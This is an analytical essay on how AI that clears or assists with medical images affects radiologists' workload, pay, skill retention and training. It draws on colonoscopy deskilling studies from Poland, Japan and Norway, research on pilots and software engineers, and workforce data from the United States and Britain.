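Many radiologists would be glad to give up the routine cases. Bernstein and colleagues cite a study of more than 35,000 American academic radiologists whose workload rose by 60% between 2008 and 2020, and link the increase to burnout. Radiologists spend most of their screening time on normal images. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* argues that seeing so many normal images may also make them more likely to miss an abnormality.

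Having AI clear the mammograms it is sure of would shorten radiologists' work more than it would change it. At PRAIM's rates, a radiologist now reads about 160 mammograms for each one with cancer, and would still read about 70 after the AI had cleared the rest. A larger share of those 70 would show the ambiguous calcium deposits that Martiniussen and colleagues describe. This is probably a good exchange for a radiologist who spends the saved time in a clinic. But every hour becomes harder for one who reads all day and whose employer fills the saved time with deferred cases from other sites.

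A survey of 6,726 radiologists in China, reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout* (Liu et al., 2024), gives some reason for caution. Burnout affected 40.9% of those who regularly used AI and 38.6% of the others, and after adjustment for other differences the odds were about 20% higher among the AI users. The association was stronger among people with heavy workloads and those less willing to accept AI. It may not be causal, since the busiest hospitals could have been the first to buy AI. The survey also did not separate AI that clears cases from other kinds. Most radiology AI gives people something more to check, and in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) Curtis Langlotz complains that this can slow radiologists down. AI that clears cases could instead reduce strain, because radiologists don't have to check its output on those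 cases.

Payment per scan can turn the same change into a pay cut. A flat fee overpays quick cases and underpays slow ones, which matters little as long as everyone gets a mixture. A reader who earned €2 per mammogram and worked at the average speeds measured in PRAIM would make €143 an hour on the ordinary mixture, at about 50 seconds per reading. With only untagged examinations, at 67 seconds each, hourly earnings would fall to €107. The fee would have to rise by a third to make up the difference. Without that increase, readers could maintain their hourly earnings only by rushing the cases that most need attention.

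American radiologists face a version of this because relative value units give each type of examination a fixed value, however long a particular one takes. Salaried readers face it too if their managers set hourly targets. An earlier edition of the European guidelines recommended 60 examinations an hour, which Hovda and colleagues used to support their estimate of a minute per reading. At PRAIM's speeds, a reader working just as carefully in both cases reads 71 examinations an hour from the ordinary mixture but 54 from deferred cases alone.

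## Studies of skill loss and skill formation

A radiologist whose easy mammograms go to an AI loses practice as well as the fees for quick reads. The breast screening trials did not measure how this affects a reader's skill, so the closest evidence comes from colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel, looks for adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) and removes them. Detection software analyses the video during the examination and draws a box around anything suspicious. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

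### Polish doctors on days without AI

Four Polish centres began using such software in late 2021 as part of a trial. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared these unaided examinations with those the same doctors had done in the roughly three months before the software arrived. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

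| | Before AI | After, AI off | After, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The rate at which the doctors found adenomas without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 patients instead of 145.

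The doctors seem to have missed mainly the less dangerous growths. They found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and they found cancer in eight patients, compared with six in the earlier period. Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist interviewed in UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, finds the cancer figures reassuring and explains that cancers and large polyps are easier to see. But the study had too few cancers to detect a moderate change in how often doctors found them.

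If AI had harmed only the doctors' unaided work, the detection rate with AI on should have been well above 28.4%, because earlier randomised trials had found that detection software raised the rate by about eight points. The last column of the table shows that it was slightly lower, though that difference could be chance. A cause that reduced detection whether AI was on or off, such as a change in the patients, would also fit the figures. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in those trials had also got used to it and did worse than usual when it was off.

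### What else changed that winter

Poland suspended its national bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, during the second period of the study. The centres used the freed capacity to examine patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests that the heavier workload could have left doctors hurried or tired. However, the doctors also had no screening examinations to do during the suspension, and the study did not count those examinations, so their total workload may have grown much less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies did.

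The change in patients is harder to rule out as an explanation. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI was introduced. But the adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from older ones, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that season and longer-term trends could also have affected the result. All four centres introduced AI within three weeks of one another, so the study has no comparison group without AI from the same winter.

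About two-thirds of the shortfall came from the five women among the 19 doctors. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. The decline was also larger at the two centres with the highest initial rates. Siddique concludes that the best performers are at the greatest risk, but Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large falls at those centres could be regression to the mean, the tendency of a group with an unusually high rate in one period to have a more ordinary one in the next.

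If AI did cause some of the decline, a change in habits is a more plausible explanation than lost skill. Three months is a very short time for doctors with decades of experience to forget how to spot an adenoma, especially since they were still practising. They did 648 unaided diagnostic examinations in the second period, only 18% fewer than in the first. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the image when they had AI, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. In a letter about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall.

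The distinction matters for oversight capacity because doctors who have got into the habit of searching less carefully may recover quickly once they know the AI is gone, whereas those who have forgotten how to search need retraining. The Polish study can't distinguish between the two. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, three of its researchers describe the study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

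### Three years of use in Japan

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. The centre installed detection software in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the two sets of rooms, so doctors there also worked both with and without AI. After matching similar patients, the researchers compared 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 without it. They tracked performance with a running total of how far results fell above or below a target, which can reveal gradual change.

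Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before AI was introduced got better at finding them without AI. Those who had started below 25% showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published with the study, calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill doctors. That claim is too strong because, as the editorial mentions, the study covered a single centre and no beginners, and developers of the software were on the research team. Three years is also long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a small loss caused by AI.

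The adenoma rate can also hold steady while the kinds of growths doctors find change. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, note that the Japanese doctors found serious growths more often without AI than with it, and suggest that the software distracts doctors with trivial ones. According to the Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East*, high-grade adenomas made up 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it, a statistically significant difference. But the real difference is small, because doctors found 79 without AI and 72 with it in equal numbers of patients. The percentages appear to be shares of all the growths found, and AI adds many small growths to that total.

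The gap in invasive cancers is larger, with 31 found without AI and 16 with it. The reply attributes this gap to chance or to unrecorded differences between the patients. These cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so doctors should have seen them with or without AI, and a difference between the patients seems more likely than distraction.

### Taking the AI away in Norway

The most direct test so far is a Norwegian study by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more, a measure that does not require laboratory results.

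| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors (over 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but the study found neither lasting learning nor a loss of skill in this group afterwards. After allowing for which doctor did each examination, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were only 3% higher than at the start, a difference well within chance. The group's unadjusted average suggests that they kept more than half of the gain, but it rose partly because the three doctors with the lowest initial rates did only 56 of the 476 examinations in the last phase. The study could still have missed a loss of skill, because the patients in the last phase were older, which makes polyps more likely, and that phase came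 about 17 months after the first on average, which gave the doctors time to improve through ordinary learning.

For the experienced doctors, the odds were 7% lower after AI than before it, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. This interval excludes the 31% decline estimated in Poland. But the Polish decline could be as small as 11%, so a modest loss would be consistent with both studies. The Norwegian measure leaves out polyps under five millimetres, which doctors are most likely to overlook.

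Pedersen and colleagues think the results differ because of timing. They tested doctors who had permanently stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors had it on some days and not on others. A doctor who will have AI again tomorrow may search less carefully today, and that effect would fade once the AI was removed. This explanation is sensible, but the Japanese doctors also alternated between working with AI and without it. Their unaided detection did not fall, so alternation alone can't account for the Polish result.

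The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have ignored it and had no reason to lose skill. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian colonoscopists for *When AI Meets Expertise*. Those early in their careers often responded to every alert, while most of those late in their careers found the alerts distracting and stopped using the software. But the Polish doctors had nearly three decades of experience on average, so if experienced doctors tend to ignore AI, they should have been among the least affected.

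The colonoscopy studies give little reason to expect a large, lasting loss of skill from AI that assists on every case. They provide less evidence about the first few days after an AI fails, when the danger is greatest in Gan and Gan's model. The Norwegian study averaged each doctor's results over the last phase, about 117 examinations per doctor, so a brief dip at the beginning would hardly show.

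### Pilots and accountants

The colonoscopists did the whole examination themselves even when the AI was on, but airline pilots lose more practice because automation flies much of each trip. Gan and Gan summarise simulator research by Casner and colleagues (2014), which found that pilots who rely on automation kept their hand-flying skills better than the mental skills that manual flight requires, such as tracking the aircraft's position. Earlier research on unused skills had also found that people lose skill at mental tasks and tasks that demand accuracy faster than at physical ones.

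This pattern is worrying for radiology. Colonoscopy depends partly on manual skill, but reading a mammogram depends almost entirely on judgement. If the same pattern holds, radiologists who stop reading some kinds of image could lose more skill than pilots who stop steering.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. Long experience may therefore give a senior radiologist little protection after a few years without ordinary mammograms. But the researchers did not assign pilots to practise more or less, and pilots who are good at flying by hand may choose to do it more often. The result is still somewhat encouraging, because employers can provide recent practice (and some regulators require it) much sooner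 than people can gain 20 years of experience.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The study covers a single group and gives no rate of decline, but it is a clearer case of deskilling than the Polish study because the accountants had stopped practising the tasks altogether.

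### People who are still learning

A trainee who relies on AI may never acquire a skill. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper on medical training, calls this "never-skilling". It uses "mis-skilling" for learning a faulty skill that looks like a real one. A before-and-after study of experienced doctors would not detect either problem.

In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic, 52 software engineers did a coding task using a programming library, a collection of ready-made code. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. They then took a quiz on what they had learned. Lenharo reports that the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work.

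Shen and Tamkin assigned people to the two groups at random, so their experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect than the colonoscopy studies do. But it covers much less. A quiz after one task can't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of using the library, and the experiment did not test whether anyone lost a skill they already had. Gan and Gan note that learning differed depending on how people used the assistant, so an average loss of 17 points does not mean that everyone who uses AI learns less.

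*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, released in April 2026, reaches the conclusion stated in its title. Less persistence would especially hurt work on deferred cases, which often need a second and third look, though a radiologist responsible for a patient has a strong reason to persist.

Some evidence from medicine is more favourable. The less experienced Norwegian doctors did no worse after a period with AI than before it. In their reply to Henry and East, the Japanese team cite a 2025 study by Orzeszko and colleagues, who found that trainees did better colonoscopies later if they had used detection software early in their training. That study was retrospective, so the two groups of trainees may have differed in other ways.

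One reason for the contrast may be how much work the AI leaves to the learner. Lenharo quotes the information scientist Kevin Crowston, who says people can perform well with AI because they are "basically borrowing skills" from it. An assistant that writes code can do most of a programmer's task. A colonoscopy trainee borrows only the skill of spotting possible polyps, which the AI marks with a box on the screen, and still has to steer the camera, inspect the bowel wall and decide whether each polyp is real.

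Tsim and colleagues cite an experiment in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations made less accurate diagnoses than students who saw none, and their confidence no longer matched their accuracy. An AI that defers the cases it is unsure of will make most of its mistakes on those cases, so trainees who see its findings on deferred mammograms will see an unusually high share of bad advice. A screening programme might do better to show trainees the AI's findings only after they have given their own.

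### Removing cases instead of assisting on them

In most of these studies, AI helped people with work they were still doing. Confidence-gated automation removes some cases completely and can leave the rest unchanged. If a programme gives radiologists the deferred mammograms without the AI's findings, they can't get into the habit of waiting for the AI to mark the image. If over-reliance caused the Polish decline, these radiologists should be less affected than the colonoscopists were. They would also keep nearly all their practice on cancers, since 59 of the 60 cancers in the invented programme are among the deferred mammograms.

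This advantage depends on how the programme sets up the work. The Spanish trial gave radiologists the AI's help with deferred examinations, and the German software added safety-net alerts. Readers in a programme that combines clearing with such support lose practice on the cleared images and may also come to rely on the AI for the others.

Radiologists lose practice on cleared images more completely than doctors did in any of the colonoscopy studies. Once the software arrives, a radiologist may go ten years without reading a plainly normal mammogram, which is closer to the accountants' situation than to the Polish doctors'. Because the images are easy, the radiologist might read them more slowly and, like low-volume readers in England, recall more healthy women without missing many more cancers. If the AI in the invented programme failed and its readers unnecessarily recalled an extra 1%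 of the 6,000 women it used to clear, 60 healthy women would have further tests, the same as the number of women with cancer in the whole programme.

For trainees, the missing images could also distort what they learn about the rest. Imagine a faint mark that appears in half of the women with cancer and 5% of the healthy women. The AI clears 6,000 mammograms, none of which has the mark, and misses one cancer among them. A trainee who learns only from the deferred mammograms sees a different relationship between the mark and cancer:

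| | All 10,000 mammograms | The 4,000 deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy women who have the mark | 5.0% | 12.6% |
| Women with the mark who have cancer | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Women without the mark who have cancer | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Among all the mammograms, cancer is 18 times as common in women with the mark as in those without it, but among the deferred ones it is only seven times as common. The trainee reads only deferred mammograms, so she has learned the right lesson for her daily work. But if the AI fails and she has to read everything, she will be too suspicious of the thousands of images without the mark.

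When AI handles only the cases it is sure of, trainees still work through every case they see, but they risk seeing too narrow a range. A teacher who knows which images the AI clears could fill this gap fairly easily by adding stored normal mammograms to what trainees read. The engineers' problem is harder to solve, because they missed the effort of working through the task themselves.

Trainees may not need to see normal images in their natural proportion. More than 99 in every 100 women screened are healthy, so much of a trainee's time on an ordinary caseload may go to images that teach very little, and a concentrated set of doubtful cases could teach more per hour. Early in training, an ordinary caseload could teach more, because beginners are still learning how much healthy breasts vary.

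An experiment could settle this by giving three groups of trainees the same number of mammograms. The first group would read an ordinary mixture alone, the second would read the same mixture with AI's help, and the third would read only deferred cases. All three would then read an ordinary mixture without AI. The numbers need to be equal because the third group might otherwise do worse simply from having read fewer mammograms. *Upskilling or deskilling?* (2025) tested AI-supported training on doctors training in radiology, but that corresponds only to the second group.

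Losing a skill may not matter if nobody needs it again. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade says he once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. The same could happen in screening if a second, independent AI were ready to take over whenever the first one failed. Until then, a programme that plans to return to full reading by radiologists if the AI fails still needs people who can read the mammograms that the AI now clears.

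## Employment and pay among radiologists and new entrants

Any plan for radiologists to resume reading every case when an AI fails assumes that they stay in the profession and that young doctors keep joining it. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do their tasks better within five years, or ten at most. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that Hinton has since said he meant only the analysis of images. By 2026 the United States had more radiologists than in 2016, and they earned more.

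Hardly any of this history involves AI that clears cases on its own. In almost all American and British hospitals, a radiologist still reads every scan, whatever software the hospital uses. The record therefore tests Hinton's forecast and the effects of AI that assists radiologists, but it is only weak evidence of what would happen if AI handled the cases it was sure of by itself.

### Numbers, departures and pay in the United States

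The main counts come from a study by Ajay Malhotra and colleagues at Yale, summarised in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. Residency is the hospital training that follows medical school.

| | 2010 | Latest year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practising radiologists | 34,328 | 38,306 (2022) | +12% |
| Radiologists per 100,000 people | 11.1 | 11.5 (2022) | +4% |
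| Radiology residents, all years | 4,584 | 5,630 (2024) | +23% |
| Residency positions | 1,090 | 1,449 (2025) | +33% |

The first row can't show whether anybody took Hinton's advice. A radiology residency often lasts five or six years, so a graduate who chose another specialty in 2017 would not have affected the count of practising radiologists until about 2022, when the count ends. The number of training positions is a better guide to what hospitals expected, and it rose by a third.

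The number of positions is a poorer guide to what graduates wanted. RT Medical, citing official data, reports that positions rose again in 2026 while the number of applicants fell. Tonie Reincke, a Texas radiologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, worries that talk of replacement discourages medical students and could worsen the shortage. A single year's fall in applicants could have many other causes.

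More radiologists are also leaving practice. Imaging Technology News' *Study Looks at Attrition Rate in Radiology Workforce* (2025) describes research that tracked departures using claims to Medicare, the American government's insurance for older people. The share of radiologists leaving each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022. In a workforce of 38,306, that is a rise from about 420 departures a year to about 960. The extra 540 departures a year outnumber the 359 residency positions that hospitals added between 2010 and 2025, which helps to explain why patients have benefited so little from the growth in training.

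Claims data show when radiologists left but not why. The American College of Radiology, whose research institute did the study, suggests burnout as a reason. It also points out that attrition had already reached 2.0% by 2019, so the pandemic was not the main cause. Nobody seems to have measured whether fear of AI or irritation with it played any part.

Stempniak, in *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*, reports that the average pay of $571,000 comes from a Medscape survey of about 177 radiologists in late 2025. The sample is small, but a larger survey by Doximity, a network for doctors, put the average at $571,749 a year earlier, as Allegretto reports in *Doximity*. The near match is a coincidence and doesn't mean pay was flat, since Doximity recorded a further 6.6% rise in 2025.

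The rise in pay is less striking over a longer period. According to Works in Progress, which used an earlier survey, radiologists earned an average of $520,000 in 2025, 48% more than in 2015. American consumer prices rose by about a third over those years, so real pay rose by roughly a tenth.

Fees, however, fell. According to the ACR Bulletin, radiologists did 13% more imaging work per Medicare patient between 2005 and 2021, while Medicare's payment per patient fell by 29.1% after inflation. Payment per unit of work therefore fell by about 37%. Radiologists who earn more despite lower fees are probably reading more scans, though private insurers and hospitals also contribute to their pay.

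Radiologists' caseloads grew by about 31% between 2018 and early 2025, or almost 5% a year, according to Radiology Business' *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden*. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives 25%, apparently for the same study. The busiest quarter of radiologists work nearly 20% more shifts than they did in 2018.

A shortage of radiologists is enough to explain their higher pay. Autor and Thompson's model would also predict higher pay if AI had taken over the less expert part of the job, but AI has so far taken over very little of the work.

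### More applicants and more hiring freezes in Britain

Every radiology department in Britain's National Health Service answered the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. The census shows that the number of consultants, the senior doctors who report most complex scans, grew by an average of 3.9% a year between 2020 and 2025, while the number of complex scans, such as CT and MRI, grew by 5.9% a year. Over the five years, the number of consultants rose by about 21% and the number of complex scans by about 33%, so each consultant had about 10% more complex scans to report.

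AI has not deterred young British doctors from applying to train in radiology. About four applied for each training place in 2013 and about eleven in 2025, and at least 99% of places were filled every year. The ratio exaggerates radiology's own appeal, because more doctors now compete for specialty training in general, but it would be surprising if applicants expected the profession to disappear.

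In 2025 about 3.1% of consultants left, and 77% of the leavers were under 60. The College puts the shortfall at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts, measured against what it thinks safe care requires. It represents radiologists, so it has an interest in a large number. Hospitals have not budgeted for those posts, and 38% of departments had a hiring freeze in 2025, twice the share of the year before. Newly qualified radiologists can therefore be unable to find a post even during a shortage.

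### Why AI has not replaced radiologists

Rising demand best explains why numbers and pay went up. Radiologists had already become much more productive once before, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. Works in Progress describes a Vancouver hospital where radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year of the change. If demand had stayed the same, the hospital would have needed about half as much radiologist time for CT. Instead, results came back faster and doctors ordered more scans. Imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and hospitals laid off no radiologists.

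The same could happen with AI in settings where demand can grow. Emergency doctors can order more CT scans, but a screening programme invites a fixed number of women, so its demand has less room to grow.

AI reads almost no scans alone, and law and money explain this better than a lack of demand, since busy hospitals have good reason to want it. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Medicare and Medicaid (the programme for people on low incomes) pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. A hospital that let AI clear a Medicare patient's scan alone would save a few minutes of a radiologist's time but lose the fee.

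The hospital could also lose its insurance. Works in Progress reports that malpractice insurers often cover only readings that a physician has reviewed, because one faulty program could harm many patients at once. The maker of IDx-DR, which reads retinal photographs without a physician, deals with this by promising to compensate clinics for the software's errors. The FDA also requires more of autonomous software than of software that assists physicians. The maker of an autonomous product must show that it will reject blurry images and any scan outside its competence.

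Payment rules can create work as well as protect it. Starting in 2001, Medicare paid radiologists an extra $7 for each screening mammogram they read with an early kind of detection software, and by 2010 they used it on about 74% of American mammograms. A study of 43 clinics found that those with the software did 20% more biopsies but did not detect more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

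If the rules requiring a radiologist are the main obstacle to automation, the current pattern of employment and pay could end quickly. A legislature can change a payment rule in a year, which is less time than it takes to train a radiologist. In content moderation, which has no such rules, machines already make 94% of decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram.

### How much time has AI saved?

AI that assists radiologists could still have reduced the need for them by making each one faster. The best evidence suggests a modest time saving that depends heavily on the hospital.

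*Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography* (Liu, Wu and colleagues) analysed 185,044 CT reports from two Beijing hospitals that had introduced software to find lung nodules, small spots that are occasionally cancer. The researchers timed junior radiologists drafting reports on chest scans, where the AI helped, and on scans of other body parts, where it did not.

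| Average minutes per report | Before AI | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anzhen, chest | 9.22 | 8.46 | 6.63 |
| Anzhen, other scans | 7.36 | 7.30 | 7.39 |
| Changgung, chest | 6.09 | 7.18 | no data |
| Changgung, other scans | 7.70 | 7.90 | no data |

With the two hospitals combined, chest reports took 0.86 minutes longer after AI was introduced, relative to other reports. That average is misleading because the mix of hospitals changed. Anzhen introduced its software more than two years before the other hospital, so it supplied 21% of the chest reports in the "before" group and 75% in the "after" group. Its chest reports were already slow before AI, so this shift would have raised the average time per chest report from about 6.7 minutes to 8.4 even if AI had changed nothing at either hospital.

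By the second year, Anzhen's radiologists were saving 2.66 minutes per chest report, more than a quarter of the original time. Changgung's radiologists took 0.90 minutes longer per report in their only year of data, but that difference could be chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that people need time to get used to the software and that Anzhen's more senior staff adapted faster. A senior radiologist checked every report at both hospitals, and the researchers did not time this step, so the saving on the whole job was probably smaller.

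*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* covers 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs at eight American sites, before and after they introduced AI. The average time from ordering a scan to the diagnosis went from 3.57 to 3.72 hours. Most of that time is waiting, and the median radiologist finished a report about nine minutes after opening the scan, so faster reading could easily fail to show up in the average.

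Scans per radiologist nearly doubled in the same study, from 5.3 to 10.4 a month. These scans are a tiny part of a radiologist's work, so the increase doesn't show a large gain in overall productivity. The hospitals may simply have assigned the scans to fewer people, and the researchers mention changes in staffing as a possible cause. AI can't have helped much by moving urgent scans up the queue, since for the typical radiologist 99.7% of its alerts arrived after the scan was open.

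Letting this AI clear scans would have saved far more time, because it found no clot in almost nine out of ten. But radiologists diagnosed a clot in 1.6% of all scans after the AI had found none, which is about 15% of the clots they diagnosed. Some of those diagnoses may have been wrong, but no hospital could have cleared every negative scan with that many possible misses. The software also gave only a yes or no answer, without a confidence score that might have helped identify the safer negatives.

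British radiology departments report similar results. About 58% use AI to help interpret images. Among the heads of those departments, 13% say it has reduced the workload, 15% say it has increased it, and the rest see no change. These answers are impressions, and some of the software was new, but the heads would probably have noticed a large reduction in work.

### How fast would imaging have to grow?

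Suppose AI reduces the radiologist time needed per examination by a share s. To keep total hours constant, the number of examinations has to grow by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

The Swedish screening trial reduced readings by 44%, so the same number of readings would cover 1.8 times as many exams. The Spanish trial's calculated reduction of 63.6% gives a factor of 2.7. Both factors overstate the time saved because they treat every reading as equally long, when easy readings are quick.

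Imaging has grown at very different rates in different places. AuntMinnie's *Is more reliance on advanced imaging leading to higher workloads?* describes one American hospital where inpatient examinations rose from 102,025 in 2012 to 118,991 in 2023, about 1.4% a year. Radiology Business' *Radiologist shortage will persist into 2055 without counteraction* reports projections that American imaging will grow by 17% to 27% over 30 years, mostly because the population is growing and aging. The table shows how long growth at each rate would take to offset the two savings.

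| Growth in imaging | Years to offset 44% | Years to offset 63.6% |
|---|---|---|
| British complex scans, 5.9% a year | 10 | 18 |
| American caseloads, about 5% a year | 12 | 21 |
| One American hospital, 1.4% a year | 41 | 72 |
| American projection, at most 0.8% a year | 73 | 127 |

If demand keeps growing at its recent rate, it would offset even a very large saving in radiologists' work within one radiologist's career, but not if growth slows to the projected rate. If AI were introduced over two or three years, the work saved would grow faster than demand in every row of the table.

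These factors apply to radiologists who read scans all day, which most don't. British consultants spend 48% of their time reporting scans, and a 2012 study of three hospitals, cited by Works in Progress, found 36%. If AI removed 63.6% of all reading in Britain, and everything else took as long as before, consultants would need about 31% less time per scan. The break-even factor would fall from 2.7 to 1.4, which British growth in complex scans would reach in a little over six years.

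That 31% is also almost exactly the shortfall the College estimates. On the College's figures, AI could take over nearly two-thirds of the country's reading and leave just enough work for its current consultants. This assumes that AI could clear brain scans and abdominal CTs as readily as mammograms, which no study has shown. For mammography alone, the effect on the profession is small. Only 6% more work elsewhere would offset the estimated saving of 6% of Norway's breast radiology posts.

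### Who would get the savings?

Some employers openly want fewer radiologists. Mitchell Katz runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. He told a panel on 25 March 2026 that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if the system were ready to take on the regulatory challenge (Radiology Business, *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*). Tech Newsday's *NYC hospital chief says AI could take over some radiology work* (2026) explains that under his proposal, AI would read images first and radiologists would see only those that looked abnormal.

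That is an AI clearing normal cases, which would be a much larger change than anything in the employment record so far. Doctors Council (2026), the union for doctors in Katz's hospitals, replied that technology should strengthen their expertise, not replace it. Katz's reason was cost. Scarcity has made radiologists expensive, so the high pay that people cite as proof of their job security is also a reason to automate their work.

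In a 2025 opinion piece summarised in Ward's *Who will get rich out of radiology AI?*, Heathcote Ruthven and Christoph Agten argue that radiologists will see little of the money saved. They predict that most of the gains will go to employers, software vendors and private-equity firms, and advise radiologists to buy a share in a practice or move towards procedures. Agten is a radiologist and Ruthven works in sales for Agten's company, so both have a business interest in the subject, and their piece offers more argument than evidence.

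Recent pay doesn't support them yet, but AI has so far produced little gain to share. Their reasoning does fit how the profession is changing. A radiologist who owns a practice keeps the money when software clears a third of the scans. An employee gets a share only by bargaining for it, which is easier when radiologists are scarce. The American College of Radiology reports that the number of radiology-only practices fell by 31% between 2014 and 2023, as larger organisations absorbed small private ones.

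In Britain, the first people to lose work might be radiologists who aren't on hospital staff. The health service spent £362 million in 2025 on outside companies, overtime and temporary radiologists to get through its scans. A department whose AI cleared some of those scans could reduce this spending before cutting permanent posts. Around 10% of British consultant radiologists now work mainly for remote-reading companies, and unlike hospital consultants, they do almost nothing but read scans.

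### Young workers in other occupations

Radiology trainees have protection that most beginners lack, because health systems plan training places years ahead and licensing rules limit how far software can replace them. In office work, a firm can stop hiring beginners as soon as it decides that AI can do their work.

The best-known evidence on AI and employment among new entrants comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company. After generative AI came into use, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to it, such as software development, fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar decline.

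A relative decline can include missed growth as well as lost jobs. If employment of young people in less exposed work grows from 100 to 110, a 16% relative decline means the exposed group falls from 100 to about 92. Of the gap of about 18, 10 is growth that did not happen and about 8 is jobs lost.

The comparison accounts for anything that affects a whole firm, such as falling sales, but it can't fully exclude causes that affect particular occupations, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom in software. The result held when the researchers left out technology firms, which weakens that explanation but doesn't eliminate it. "Exposed" describes what AI could do in an occupation, not whether a given employer was using AI or had turned anyone away because of it.

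Other researchers have found almost no effect of AI on employment or pay. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked Danish workers' answers about chatbots to official records of their pay and hours. They found no average effect in any of 11 exposed occupations and could rule out average effects larger than about 2%. Yale's Budget Lab (2025) found no clear disruption in the US mix of occupations.

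These results don't necessarily conflict. If young people in exposed occupations made up 2% of all workers, a 16% fall among them would reduce total employment by only 0.3%, which is too small to detect in a study of the whole economy. Denmark may also differ from the United States. All three studies used data from 2025 or earlier, when AI could do much less office work on its own than it can now.

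If firms are hiring fewer beginners, whatever the cause, the missing junior loop that Catalini and colleagues describe could already have begun in some office professions. Job counts can't confirm this because they don't measure how much beginners learn.

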